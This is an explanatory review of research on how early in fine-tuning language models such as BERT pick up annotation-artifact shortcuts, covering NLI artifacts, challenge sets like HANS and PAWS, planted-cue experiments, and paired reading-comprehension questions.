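# How early in fine-tuning language models acquire annotation-artifact heuristics

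## Annotation artifacts and the course of a fine-tuning run

An annotation artifact is a pattern, introduced when a dataset is made, that predicts the correct label without the reasoning the dataset is meant to test. The best-known cases come from datasets for which crowdworkers (paid online workers) wrote sentences to order. Workers asked to write a false sentence often use *not* or *nobody*, so a language model trained on many such sentences can score well by treating those words as signs of falsehood. Such a decision rule is called a heuristic. It has been clear since about 2018 that models adopt these heuristics, but it is less clear when in training they do so, and whether training examples that contradict a heuristic ever undo it. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, and models of similar size.

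### How the artifacts got into the data

Much of this work uses natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 550,152 training pairs. About 2,500 workers saw the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the sample answers "There are animals outdoors," "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch." *A Broad-Coverage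 Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) followed much the same procedure for MultiNLI (MNLI), with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Five genres supply the 392,702 training pairs and the "matched" test set, and the other five supply the "mismatched" test set.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on hypotheses without their premises. The correct label depends on the premise, so on a dataset without artifacts the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

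| Test set | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

For the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks," which is an example of the negation artifact. Gururangan and colleagues found *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* among the strong indicators of contradiction. They suspect that the instructions caused some of the workers' other habits, since *animal* and *outdoors* are among the top words for entailment in SNLI.

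Other artifacts lie in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. Annotators can quickly write a true sentence by copying the premise and trimming it. In MNLI, the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" has the entailed hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11," in which *got* is the only new word. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis for 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of the others, so high word overlap is evidence of entailment.

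These two artifacts differ greatly in how many counterexamples they have, which matters for any question about timing. A counterexample is an example that contains the artifact but whose label the heuristic gets wrong. Williams and colleagues report that 31% of MNLI development pairs contain a negation and that 48% of those are contradictions. The rule "negation means contradiction" would therefore be wrong on about half the pairs it covers, and a model would meet counterexamples in nearly every batch. For complete word overlap, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In one of the 261, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency." *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained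 Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 such counterexamples, so the criteria or the text processing must differ. On either count, they make up less than 0.2% of the training set.

The problem extends beyond two corpora. Poliak and colleagues (2018) found that hypothesis-only models beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019). Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model does not obviously help. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on data that GPT-4 wrote, which suggests that GPT-4 reproduces the crowdworkers' habits and follows them more consistently. Dataset builders still test for artifacts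 this way. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, two 27-billion-parameter models scored between 21% and 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Such a low score shows that a dataset is free of artifacts only if the classifier was trained on that dataset's hypotheses, because a model would learn the artifacts from that training.

### Test sets on which the heuristics fail

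A hypothesis-only score measures artifacts in the data, but it doesn't show whether a model that reads both sentences uses them. Accuracy on held-out data from the training source, called in-distribution accuracy, doesn't show this either, because crowdworkers with the same habits wrote the test examples. To detect a heuristic, researchers need a challenge set, which is a test set on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

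Gururangan and colleagues labeled a test example "hard" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it wrong and "easy" if it got it right. The strongest of the three NLI models they tested scored 87.6% on the easy part of MNLI matched and 64.1% on the hard part (MNLI-hard). The gap is large, but 64.1% is still far above chance, so the model was using more than hypothesis artifacts. Hard examples may also be difficult for unrelated reasons, and they still contain artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if the contradictions containing *no* are removed, the word becomes a cue for the other two labels.

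HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues, specifically targets word overlap. Its 30 templates each generate 1,000 sentence pairs and cover three nested heuristics: that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, any contiguous stretch of its words, or any complete phrase in its parse tree. For each heuristic, five templates generate pairs where the heuristic gives the correct label, and five generate counterexamples.

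The premise "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers," because in the premise the managers do the helping. The overlap heuristic still predicts "entailment," since every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. HANS labels such pairs "non-entailment," a label that merges neutral and contradiction because the choice between them is often unclear. In a sister template, "The authors were supported by the tourists" does entail "The tourists supported the authors," so the same heuristic happens to be right. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 100% on the sister template and 0% on the first, as would a model that ignored word order. A model that relies only on overlap gets 50% on HANS as a whole, so accuracy on the non-entailment half is usually the informative number.

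McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the grammatical knowledge HANS requires. Other tests had shown that it tracks subjects and objects well, and when they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI, its HANS accuracy became very high. They think MNLI does too little to train a model to use the grammatical knowledge it already has.

PAWS is the equivalent test for paraphrase detection. Models for this task are usually trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions labeled by whether they mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found that only 20% of the roughly 1,000 QQP pairs with identical words in a different order are non-paraphrases. They generated new pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into German and back, then had people judge the results. This produced 108,463 pairs such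 as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York." BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs drawn from QQP. Answering "paraphrase" every time would have done about as well, since 31.3% of the Quora portion of PAWS are true paraphrases. Later work often tests on this portion's development set, which has only 677 pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

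### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

BERT learns in two stages (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). In pretraining, the model fills in masked words in books and Wikipedia text and judges whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, the experimenter adds a new output layer and continues training on labeled examples. The smaller BERT has 110 million weights, and fine-tuning updates all of them. For a three-label task, the new layer has only 2,304 weights (768 per label), which start at random values.

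At each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of examples and assigns a probability to every label for each one. The loss on an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct label, so it is large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident correct answer. The training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly to lower the average loss over the batch. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 and three epochs.

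MNLI has 392,702 examples, so an epoch takes about 12,270 steps with batches of 32. The figures in the last column below are calculated as if the 261 overlap counterexamples were spread evenly over the epoch.

| Point in training | Share of an epoch | Examples read | Overlap counterexamples read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.8% | 3,200 | about 2 |
| 1,227 steps | 10% | about 39,300 | about 26 |
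| 12,272 steps | 100% | 392,702 | 261 |
| 36,816 steps | 300% | each pair three times | each of the 261 three times |

"Early" could describe any of the first three rows. By step 100 the model has trained on about two pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, and by the end of the first epoch it has trained on all of them. If a model acquired a heuristic within 300 steps and had half lost it by step 9,000, an experimenter who saved one checkpoint per epoch would see neither change.

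Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) note in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* that one checkpoint per epoch is common practice. They evaluated ten times per epoch and recommend doing so. They also fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only the random values in the output layer and the order of the training data, and found that both affected the results about equally. On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed and performed about as well as guessing the most common label. A timeline from a single run is therefore weak evidence about timelines in general.

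The choice of when to stop also matters. In early stopping, the experimenter ends a run, or returns to its best checkpoint, once accuracy on held-out data stops improving. (Dodge and colleagues use the term for abandoning the least promising of several parallel runs.) The held-out data normally come from the training source, where the counterexamples are too rare to affect accuracy much. If they are as rare in MNLI's 10,000 matched development pairs as in the training set, there are between 7 and 19 of them, and solving all of them instead of none would raise accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Chance differences between runs are larger. When McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, development accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, the same models ranged from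 0.0% to 66.2%. Early stopping on in-distribution accuracy therefore cannot separate models that use syntactic features from models that use something close to a bag of words, which is how *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better and worse models on the overlap part of HANS.

### What "learned" can mean

The claim that a model "learned the heuristic in the first epoch" can refer to three different measurements. The first is fit, which means that the model gives a training example's assigned label the highest probability. The second is dependence on the cue, which experimenters test by adding or removing the cue without changing the correct answer and checking whether the prediction changes. The third is accuracy on a challenge set, which may rise or fall between checkpoints.

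Training loss and HANS score often improve together, but the 261 overlap counterexamples in MNLI show how the loss could fall without the score changing. In 133 of them (51%), the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" with "I care." McCoy and colleagues observe that a model could handle these with a second shortcut, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction. Such a model would still answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap and the premise has no negation. The overlap templates of HANS contain no negation, so the model's score on them would not change, and anyone who watched only the training loss would wrongly conclude that the model was giving up the overlap heuristic.

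Accuracy on a challenge set can mislead too. In one experiment that added HANS-like examples to the training data, McCoy and colleagues included passive sentences labeled non-entailment but left out those labeled entailment. BERT's accuracy on the omitted kind fell to 0%, from 100% after training on MNLI alone. BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. An experimenter who tested only the non-entailment passives would have concluded that it had learned the grammar of the passive.

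The claim under test is about order. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, put it in a form that is common in the literature: models tend to pick up easy but unreliable features at an early stage of training, and longer fine-tuning can improve how well they generalize. In terms of examples, it has two parts:

- During fine-tuning, a model first fits the heuristic-consistent examples, those that the heuristic labels correctly.
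- It fits the counterexamples late, after average accuracy has leveled off, or never.

The first part can be true while the second is false. If a model fits the heuristic-consistent pairs by step 500 and the counterexamples by step 5,000, the order is as claimed, but the model has fit both before the first epoch ends, and ordinary training would fix the problem. Tu and colleagues saw accuracy on counterexamples level off several epochs after average accuracy did, which supports the second part for word overlap in MNLI. Negation may follow a different schedule, because almost every batch contains counterexamples to that heuristic.

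## Experiments that plant a known cue in the training data

It is hard to tell when a model starts relying on a real artifact such as the word *not*. Adding *not* to a sentence also changes its meaning, so if a model treats the two versions differently, the cue may not be the reason. Some experimenters therefore add a meaningless feature, called a planted cue, to the training text and choose how often it agrees with the label. They can then test the same sentence with a cue for the right label, a cue for a wrong label or no cue, and any difference in the model's answers must come from the cue.

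### A digit that gives away the label

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) ran the most informative experiment of this kind in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They assigned each MNLI label a digit (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral) and put a digit in front of 30% of the training hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis "Jobs never held onto an idea for long" contradicts the premise "What's truly striking, though, is that Jobs has never really let this idea go," so its correct digit is 0. The digit matched the label in a share *m* of the marked examples. They fine-tuned BERT on four versions of the dataset, with *m* set to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

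With *m* = 0.9, about 106,000 training examples (27%) have a digit that matches their label and about 11,800 (3%) have one that doesn't. In an average batch of 32, nearly nine examples support the rule "answer with the digit's label" and about one contradicts it. The rule has about 45 times as many counterexamples as the 261 that McCoy and colleagues counted for word overlap. With *m* = 0.6, nearly six examples per batch support the rule and nearly four contradict it.

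Utama and colleagues tested models on three versions of the MNLI matched development set: the original, a "biased" version with the right digit on every hypothesis, and an "anti-biased" version with a wrong digit on every hypothesis. A model that relied only on the digit would score 100% on the biased version and 0% on the anti-biased one, while a model that ignored the digit would score the same on all three.

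Early in training, BERT's accuracy reached about 100% on the biased test and fell to almost 0% on the anti-biased test. The effect was stronger at higher *m*. The caption of the published plot says this happened in "less than 10K training steps," but the horizontal axis counts examples. With batches of 32, 10,000 steps would be 81% of an epoch, while 10,000 examples are 2.5%, or about 310 steps. The axis must be right, because it runs to 796,000, which is about two epochs if it counts examples but would be about 65 if it counted steps. Utama and colleagues trained their standard MNLI models for three epochs.

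A smaller run supports the earlier date. Utama and colleagues trained BERT for one pass over 5,000 examples, or 1.3% of MNLI. It scored 93% on the biased test, 5% on the anti-biased test and 40% on the original. The first two scores show that BERT had learned to follow the digit. The third is close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so BERT had learned very little about inference.

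This early model usually gave its chosen label a probability of only about 0.4, compared with 0.33 for a uniform guess. The loss on a correct answer at that probability is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, compared with 1.10 for the uniform guess. Accuracy on the biased test had nearly tripled, but the loss on a typical correct answer had fallen by only about a sixth. An experimenter who watched the loss could easily have missed the change.

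A model trained on 2,000 examples for three epochs was much more confident. It scored 98% on the biased test, 8% on the anti-biased test and 61% on the original. By then it could often judge sentences that had no digit, but it still followed the digit almost every time one was present.

The near-zero score on wrong digits did not last. The table gives the accuracy Utama and colleagues reported at the end of training, and the gap between the biased and anti-biased tests.

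| Share of right digits (*m*) | No digit | Right digit | Wrong digit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 83.6% | 97.1% | 61.7% | 35.4 points |
| 0.8 | 83.7% | 95.3% | 70.4% | 24.9 points |
| 0.7 | 83.9% | 92.8% | 75.5% | 17.3 points |
| 0.6 | 84.1% | 90.9% | 78.5% | 12.4 points |

BERT scores 84.5% on the original development set when trained without planted digits. All four models score within one percentage point of that, so ordinary development accuracy gives almost no sign that they use the digit.

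BERT could have learned from the counterexamples and still show the remaining gap. Suppose the wrong digits are split evenly between the two wrong labels. With *m* = 0.9, a given digit is then 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely on an example with the matching label as on an example with either other label. To minimize its average loss on the training data, a model should go against the digit only if the sentences favor another label by more than 18 to 1. With *m* = 0.6, the factor is only 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the sentences should outweigh the digit more often. The gaps in the table also shrink as *m* falls.

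A model that can't yet infer the label from the sentences does best by following the digit every time, even if 10% of the digits are wrong. The early near-zero score therefore shows that BERT learned the digit first, but not that the digit kept it from learning inference. The final accuracy on unmarked text suggests that the digit interfered with that learning very little.

Utama and colleagues used this early stage to find training examples that a heuristic might solve. They briefly trained a copy of BERT on a small sample of ordinary, unmarked data, then weighted the main model's loss on each example by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the copy gave to the correct label. Examples that the copy classified confidently and correctly therefore had little effect on the main model's training. With this reweighting, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6%.

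Utama and colleagues then tested what happens if these examples regain their weight during training. At each step they raised the copy's probabilities to a power α and rescaled them to sum to one. They lowered α steadily from 1 to a final value *a*. With *a* = 0, the probabilities are uniform at the end, so every example has the same weight. For models trained on QQP and tested on PAWS, the lower *a* was, the lower the challenge score, and with *a* = 0 the benefit was gone. They conclude that models can still learn shortcuts at the end of training. The experiment is too coarse to date the learning that precisely, since with *a* = 0, α is already 0.5 halfway through training. It does show that protecting a model from a heuristic only in the first part of training isn't enough, because BERT can also learn these heuristics later, though it usually learns them early.

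### A cue with no counterexamples

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) put an unusual form of double quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment training examples and in no others, so the mark always predicted entailment. If a third of MNLI's labels are entailment, that is about 13,000 pairs, or 3% of the training set. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for six epochs and tested it on MNLI-hard with the mark in front of every hypothesis.

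DistilBERT got 100% of the entailment examples right and 0% of the contradiction and neutral examples, so it answered "entailment" every time. On the ordinary development set, which doesn't have the mark, it scored 81.96%, compared with 82.37% for a DistilBERT trained on unaltered data.

The mark overrode everything else only when it was present. On unmarked MNLI the model scored 82%, which it could not have done if it ignored everything complex, so Du and colleagues go too far in taking the result as evidence that models rely exclusively on simple features. The training data also favored letting the mark override other features. By the reasoning about odds above, a cue that is never wrong in training should get unlimited weight, and no training example would push the model to give it less.

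Comparing this with the digit experiment suggests that counterexamples matter a lot, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models, cues and output layers. BERT's training data contained far more right digits than DistilBERT's contained quotation marks, but it also contained about 11,800 wrong digits per epoch when *m* was 0.9. After three epochs, BERT classified 61.7% of the wrong-digit examples correctly. DistilBERT's training data contained no counterexamples, and the model showed no recovery after six epochs.

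Du and colleagues also tried to weaken the cue's effect by training a second model with less certain target labels on examples that showed signs of a shortcut. With the mark in place, this model got 30.45% of the contradictions and 17.53% of the neutral examples right, so it still followed the mark most of the time.

These results don't show when DistilBERT learned the mark, because Du and colleagues report results only for the finished model. Their claim that models pick up shortcuts in "very early" iterations comes from a separate experiment with MNLI's own artifacts.

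### Token attributions over five epochs

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a January 2026 preprint that has not passed peer review, is a newer attempt to find when a model learns a planted cue, and it looks at which words the model uses. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on SST-2 (judging whether a passage from a film review is positive or negative) and QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). In half of the experiments, 80% of the training examples began with an artificial token that matched the label, but the validation examples did not.

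After each epoch, Dhayalkar computed an attribution for every token, which is an estimate of how much that token affected the model's output. He then compared how the tokens of 500 validation examples ranked after successive epochs. The "explanation drift" at epoch *t* is

*D*ₜ = 1 − (average rank correlation between the attributions after epochs *t* − 1 and *t*).

A low value means the token ranking has hardly changed. Five epochs give four values, *D*₂ to *D*₅. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch *t* for which the average of *D*ₜ and *D*ₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median of all four values.

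In all eight combinations of model, task and cue condition, this point came at epoch 3. Dhayalkar takes this to mean that the evidence a model uses becomes stable early, but the formula gives epoch 3 for any drift curve that falls at every step. If *D*₂ > *D*₃ > *D*₄ > *D*₅, the median is (*D*₃ + *D*₄)/2. Epoch 2 fails because its average, (*D*₂ + *D*₃)/2, is higher than the median. Epoch 3 passes because its average equals the median.

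Two invented curves show how little the result depends on the data:

| *D*₂, *D*₃, *D*₄, *D*₅ | Median | Average at epoch 2 | Average at epoch 3 | Stabilization point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.150 | Epoch 3 |
| 0.40, 0.39, 0.38, 0.37 | 0.385 | 0.395 | 0.385 | Epoch 3 |

In the second curve, almost nothing has stabilized. The result would also depend on the length of the run. For a steadily falling curve and an odd number of epochs *T*, the formula gives epoch (*T* + 1)/2, so a nine-epoch run would "stabilize" at epoch 5. Dhayalkar's verbal definition also differs slightly from the formula. It requires drift to stay below the threshold for two consecutive epochs, which first happens at epoch 4 for a steadily falling curve of four values.

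Dhayalkar also measured the share of total attribution that went to the planted token in 200 training examples, which doesn't depend on the formula. He reports that this share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high, which is some evidence that the models' use of the token kept changing after the first epoch. But one measurement per epoch would miss a change like the one Utama and colleagues saw in the first 2.5% of an epoch. Dhayalkar also didn't test the models with the wrong token, so the attributions can't show how often the token decided the answer. He suggests in the preprint that stopping near epoch 3 could preserve accuracy on challenge sets, but he didn't test this, and a "TODO" beside the suggestion marks it for possible removal.

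### Planted cues in larger models

The experiments so far used models with at most 110 million weights. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026), an ACL student research workshop paper, tested Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which are about ten times that size. In one experiment, Singh took a chosen share of the SST-2 training examples and put the negative ones in capital letters and the positive ones in lowercase.

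The table gives accuracy on test sentences without the planted pattern.

| Share of training examples with the cue | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| 99% | 49.0% | 60.2% |

Guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy, so the Llama model had lost all measurable ability to judge sentiment without the cue. Most of the gap between accuracy with and without the cue appeared as the share of training examples containing it rose from 95% to 99%. Over that range, the gap grew from 17.8 to about 51 points for Llama and from 19.0 to about 39 points for Gemma.

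Singh's probing experiments on SST-2 used 2,000 training examples. If these results come from the same runs, raising the share of altered examples from 95% to 99% reduced the number of unaltered ones from 100 to 20. A later comparison also used 99%, but with 10,000 training examples, which left 100 unaltered. Llama scored 69.6% without the cue and Gemma 61.2%. Llama's collapse therefore probably depended on the number of unaltered examples as well as their share.

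The kind of cue also mattered. Singh put "Speaker 1:" before positive examples and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. After training with these prefixes on 99% of the examples, Gemma still scored 84.2% without them. The models could easily tell the two prefixes apart, so a failure to notice them doesn't explain why this kind of cue had a different effect.

Singh's accuracy figures come from finished models, so they don't show when Llama or Gemma began to use letter case. During training, after every 10% of the run, he fitted two linear classifiers, called probes, to the model's internal activations. One predicted the sentiment and the other predicted whether the cue was present or which form it took. He then measured how closely the two probes' directions aligned. With the capitalization cue, alignment in the deeper layers rose early and stayed high. These measurements show when the model's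 internal representations changed, but there are no accuracy figures from the same points to show when its answers changed.

There are also reasons to wait for a replication. Singh tested a training penalty meant to reduce this alignment, and in four of the six comparisons it raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points, which would be a surprising coincidence. The plots meant to show the same trends with other random seeds are titled "Illustrative seed-variation envelopes," so it is unclear whether they show real runs.

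Models face a harder case when the intended feature and the cue agree on every training example. In informal, unreviewed experiments, Qwen3-1.7B learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language rather than by whether they were code. The experimenters repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a "strength" score based on which other features the model passed over in its favor. The scores predicted which feature the model would use in 92.4% of pairs left out of the calculation. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

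When the experimenters added counterexamples labeled by the weaker feature, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data. That fits the difference between Singh's smaller and larger training sets for Llama, though not for Gemma. These experiments tested only finished models, so they can rank cues by which one a model ends up using but can't show when the model started using it.

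### How closely planted cues resemble real artifacts

The test sentences in the digit experiment differ only in their digits, so the digits caused the difference in accuracy. BERT's answers depended on the digits within about 10,000 training examples, but BERT may not learn to rely on negation or word overlap on the same schedule. The table compares the digit with MNLI's own artifacts, using counts from Williams and colleagues for negation and from McCoy and colleagues for overlap.

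| Cue | Share of examples with the cue | How often the heuristic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, *m* = 0.9 | 30% | 90% |
| Digit, *m* = 0.6 | 30% | 60% |
| Negation | 31% | 48% |
| Complete word overlap | 0.6% | 89% |

Negation is about as common as the digit but much less reliable than even the weakest digit that Utama and colleagues tried. Complete word overlap is about as reliable as their strongest digit but roughly 50 times rarer, and they tested no digit that rare. The digit is also easier to find because it is a single token at the start of the hypothesis, whereas a model has to compare two sentences to detect overlap.

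Utama and colleagues provide some evidence on how much weaker the early effect of real artifacts is. They trained ten copies of BERT on ordinary MNLI, each on a different sample of 2,000 examples for three epochs. One copy learned nothing. They then split the development set into easy and hard examples by the method used for MNLI-hard, but with a simple overlap-based model. The other nine copies scored 79–85% on the easy examples and 56–59% on the hard ones. When they split the set with a hypothesis-only model instead, the scores were 72–77% and 48–50%.

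These gaps of roughly 20 to 30 points are consistent with early use of artifacts, but they are far smaller than the 90-point gap between right and wrong digits after the same amount of training. As with MNLI-hard, part of each gap may exist because some examples are harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

The planted digit and word overlap also differ late in training. After full training on ordinary MNLI, BERT scored 51.8% on HANS counterexamples in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, 7.4% on those in which it is a contiguous stretch of the premise, and 14.5% on those in which it is a complete phrase from the premise. With the strongest digit, it scored 61.7% on counterexamples. HANS sentences look unlike most of MNLI, which may account for part of the difference. BERT also had about 11,800 counterexamples to learn from in the digit experiment, but only a few hundred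 for overlap.

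## Paired easy and hard questions in reading comprehension

A planted digit has nothing to do with the text around it, so it can't show when a model learns a heuristic that involves some reading. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied two such heuristics in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* The task was reading comprehension, in which a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. They made two versions of every question. A simple heuristic is enough to answer the shortcut version, while the challenging version should require the model to recognize a paraphrase. Both versions have the same topic and almost always the same wording, so comparing them is fairer than comparing easy and hard questions from different parts of a dataset.

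The questions came from SQuAD, a large set of crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia passages. Many of them have an easy solution. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question that asks what to find to tell a normal fault from a thrust fault. The passage contains a sentence that begins "Finding the key bed" and then repeats much of the question, so a model can find the answer, "the key bed," by matching words, without knowing any geology.

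### Building the pairs

One of the two heuristics is question word matching, which means answering *who* with a person, *when* with a date and *where* with a place. To build the QWM-Para dataset around it, Lai and colleagues took SQuAD questions that begin with those words and reworded them by machine translation from English to German, then Chinese, then back to English. They kept a question only if at most 25% of its content words appeared in the sentence with the answer. The challenging version has the full passage. For the shortcut version, they kept the sentence with the answer but deleted the others that mention the kind of thing the question asks for.

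One question in QWM-Para is "When did Luther graduate?" In the challenging version, the passage says that Luther entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and "received his master's degree in 1506," so a model has to connect graduating with receiving a degree. The shortcut version lacks the sentence about 1501, so a model can pick 1506, the only date left, without knowing what "graduate" means.

The other heuristic, simple matching, is to take the answer from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. For SpM-Para, Lai and colleagues chose questions with more than 75% of their content words in the answer sentence, and this time they reworded that sentence instead of the question. The challenging passage contains only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut passage also contains the original. They shuffled the sentences of every passage so that a model couldn't learn to look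 for two similar sentences in a row.

QWM-Para has 6,306 training pairs and 766 test pairs, and SpM-Para has 7,562 and 952. Both are tiny next to MNLI.

Lai and colleagues checked 20 training pairs from each dataset by hand, 80 questions in total. The heuristic solved 36 of the 40 shortcut questions. Only 30 of the 40 challenging questions worked as intended, because mistranslation left four without an answer and six could be solved without recognizing a paraphrase. Some of the paraphrases are also poor. In one SpM-Para item, the question is "Why do these defections occur?" but the reworded passage refers to "errors," which are not defections.

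The challenging questions also differ from MNLI's counterexamples, for which the overlap heuristic gives a definite wrong answer. In the Luther passage, question word matching correctly narrows the answer to a date but doesn't determine whether it is 1501 or 1506.

### Learning speed when BERT trains on one version

To compare difficulty, Lai and colleagues trained BERT separately on the shortcut and challenging versions of the questions and measured how well it answered its training questions. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit based on how many words the predicted and correct answers share. On QWM-Para, BERT reached 90% F1 after 250 steps with shortcut questions and 350 with challenging ones. They report that BERT also reached this level sooner with shortcut questions on SpM-Para.

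These step counts come from a sample of 1,000 pairs, because BERT learned the full datasets within one or two epochs, which left little room for comparison. With a batch size of 6, an epoch of 1,000 questions takes about 167 steps, so BERT needed about 1.5 epochs for the shortcut questions and 2.1 for the challenging ones.

That is a modest lead, and the estimate is imprecise. The plot's axis has a label every 50 steps, so if Lai and colleagues measured F1 only at those points, the true difference could be anywhere from 50 to 150 steps. BERT learned the intended task here only about half an epoch later than the easy one, whereas in the planted-digit experiment by Utama and colleagues, it followed the digit almost perfectly while it could barely do the intended task.

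Lai and colleagues also tested how much of BERT's final layer each version requires. This layer represents each word with 768 numbers, called hidden units, which the output layer uses to locate the answer. They masked some of the units and trained for 400 steps. BERT reached 91% F1 on the shortcut questions with 96 units, but needed 384 for the challenging ones. They tried only doublings (24, 48, 96 and so on), so the challenging questions could require anywhere between two and eight times as many units.

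They interpret this as a difference in the number of parameters each skill needs, but the test doesn't rule out a difference in learning speed. The unmasked model took 350 steps to reach 90% on the challenging questions, and the masked models were trained for only 400, so a masked model that fell short may have needed more steps rather than more parameters. Masking the last layer also leaves nearly all of BERT's weights in use.

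BERT fits the shortcut versions of the questions sooner, but neither test shows that it used the heuristic to solve them. A model that recognizes paraphrases can also answer them, and deleting the competing dates makes the question easier for any method, including guessing. In SpM-Para, the shortcut passage contains the answer at least twice, and Lai and colleagues counted every occurrence as correct during training, which also helps a model that guesses.

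### The gap during mixed training

In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues trained BERT and BiDAF on mixes of the two versions, with either 10% or 90% shortcut questions, and tested them on both versions as training went on. BiDAF is an older model with 5 million weights and no BERT-style pretraining. A model that can answer a question only in its shortcut version is probably using the heuristic, so they took the gap between the F1 scores on the two versions as a sign of how much a model relied on it.

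In all eight combinations, the gap rose steeply at the start because the models improved much faster on the shortcut questions. The table shows how the gap changed after its peak. The number of epochs follows from the batch sizes (30 for BiDAF and 6 for BERT) and the range of the published plots.

| Model and dataset | Epochs plotted | Gap with 10% shortcut questions | Gap with 90% shortcut questions |
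|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, QWM-Para | 4.8 | Fell slightly | Stayed level |
| BiDAF, SpM-Para | 9.9 | Fell slightly | Stayed level |
| BERT, QWM-Para | 0.5 | Fell slightly | Fell slightly |
| BERT, SpM-Para | 0.8 | Stayed level | Stayed level |

BiDAF on QWM-Para fits the claim best. When 10% of the training questions were shortcut questions, its gap fell from a peak of 0.27 to 0.24 while its F1 on challenging questions rose above 60%. When 90% were, its score on challenging questions barely changed for 800 steps after its F1 on shortcut questions reached about 85%, and the gap stayed high. But even in the first case, where 90% of the training questions were challenging, nearly nine-tenths of the peak gap remained.

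The share of shortcut questions made no clear difference to whether the gap fell for BERT. Lai and colleagues place the early rise in the "first few epochs," which is true only of BiDAF. BERT's plots end before the first epoch is complete, although their settings give it three, so the plots don't show whether BERT caught up on the challenging questions in the second or third epoch.

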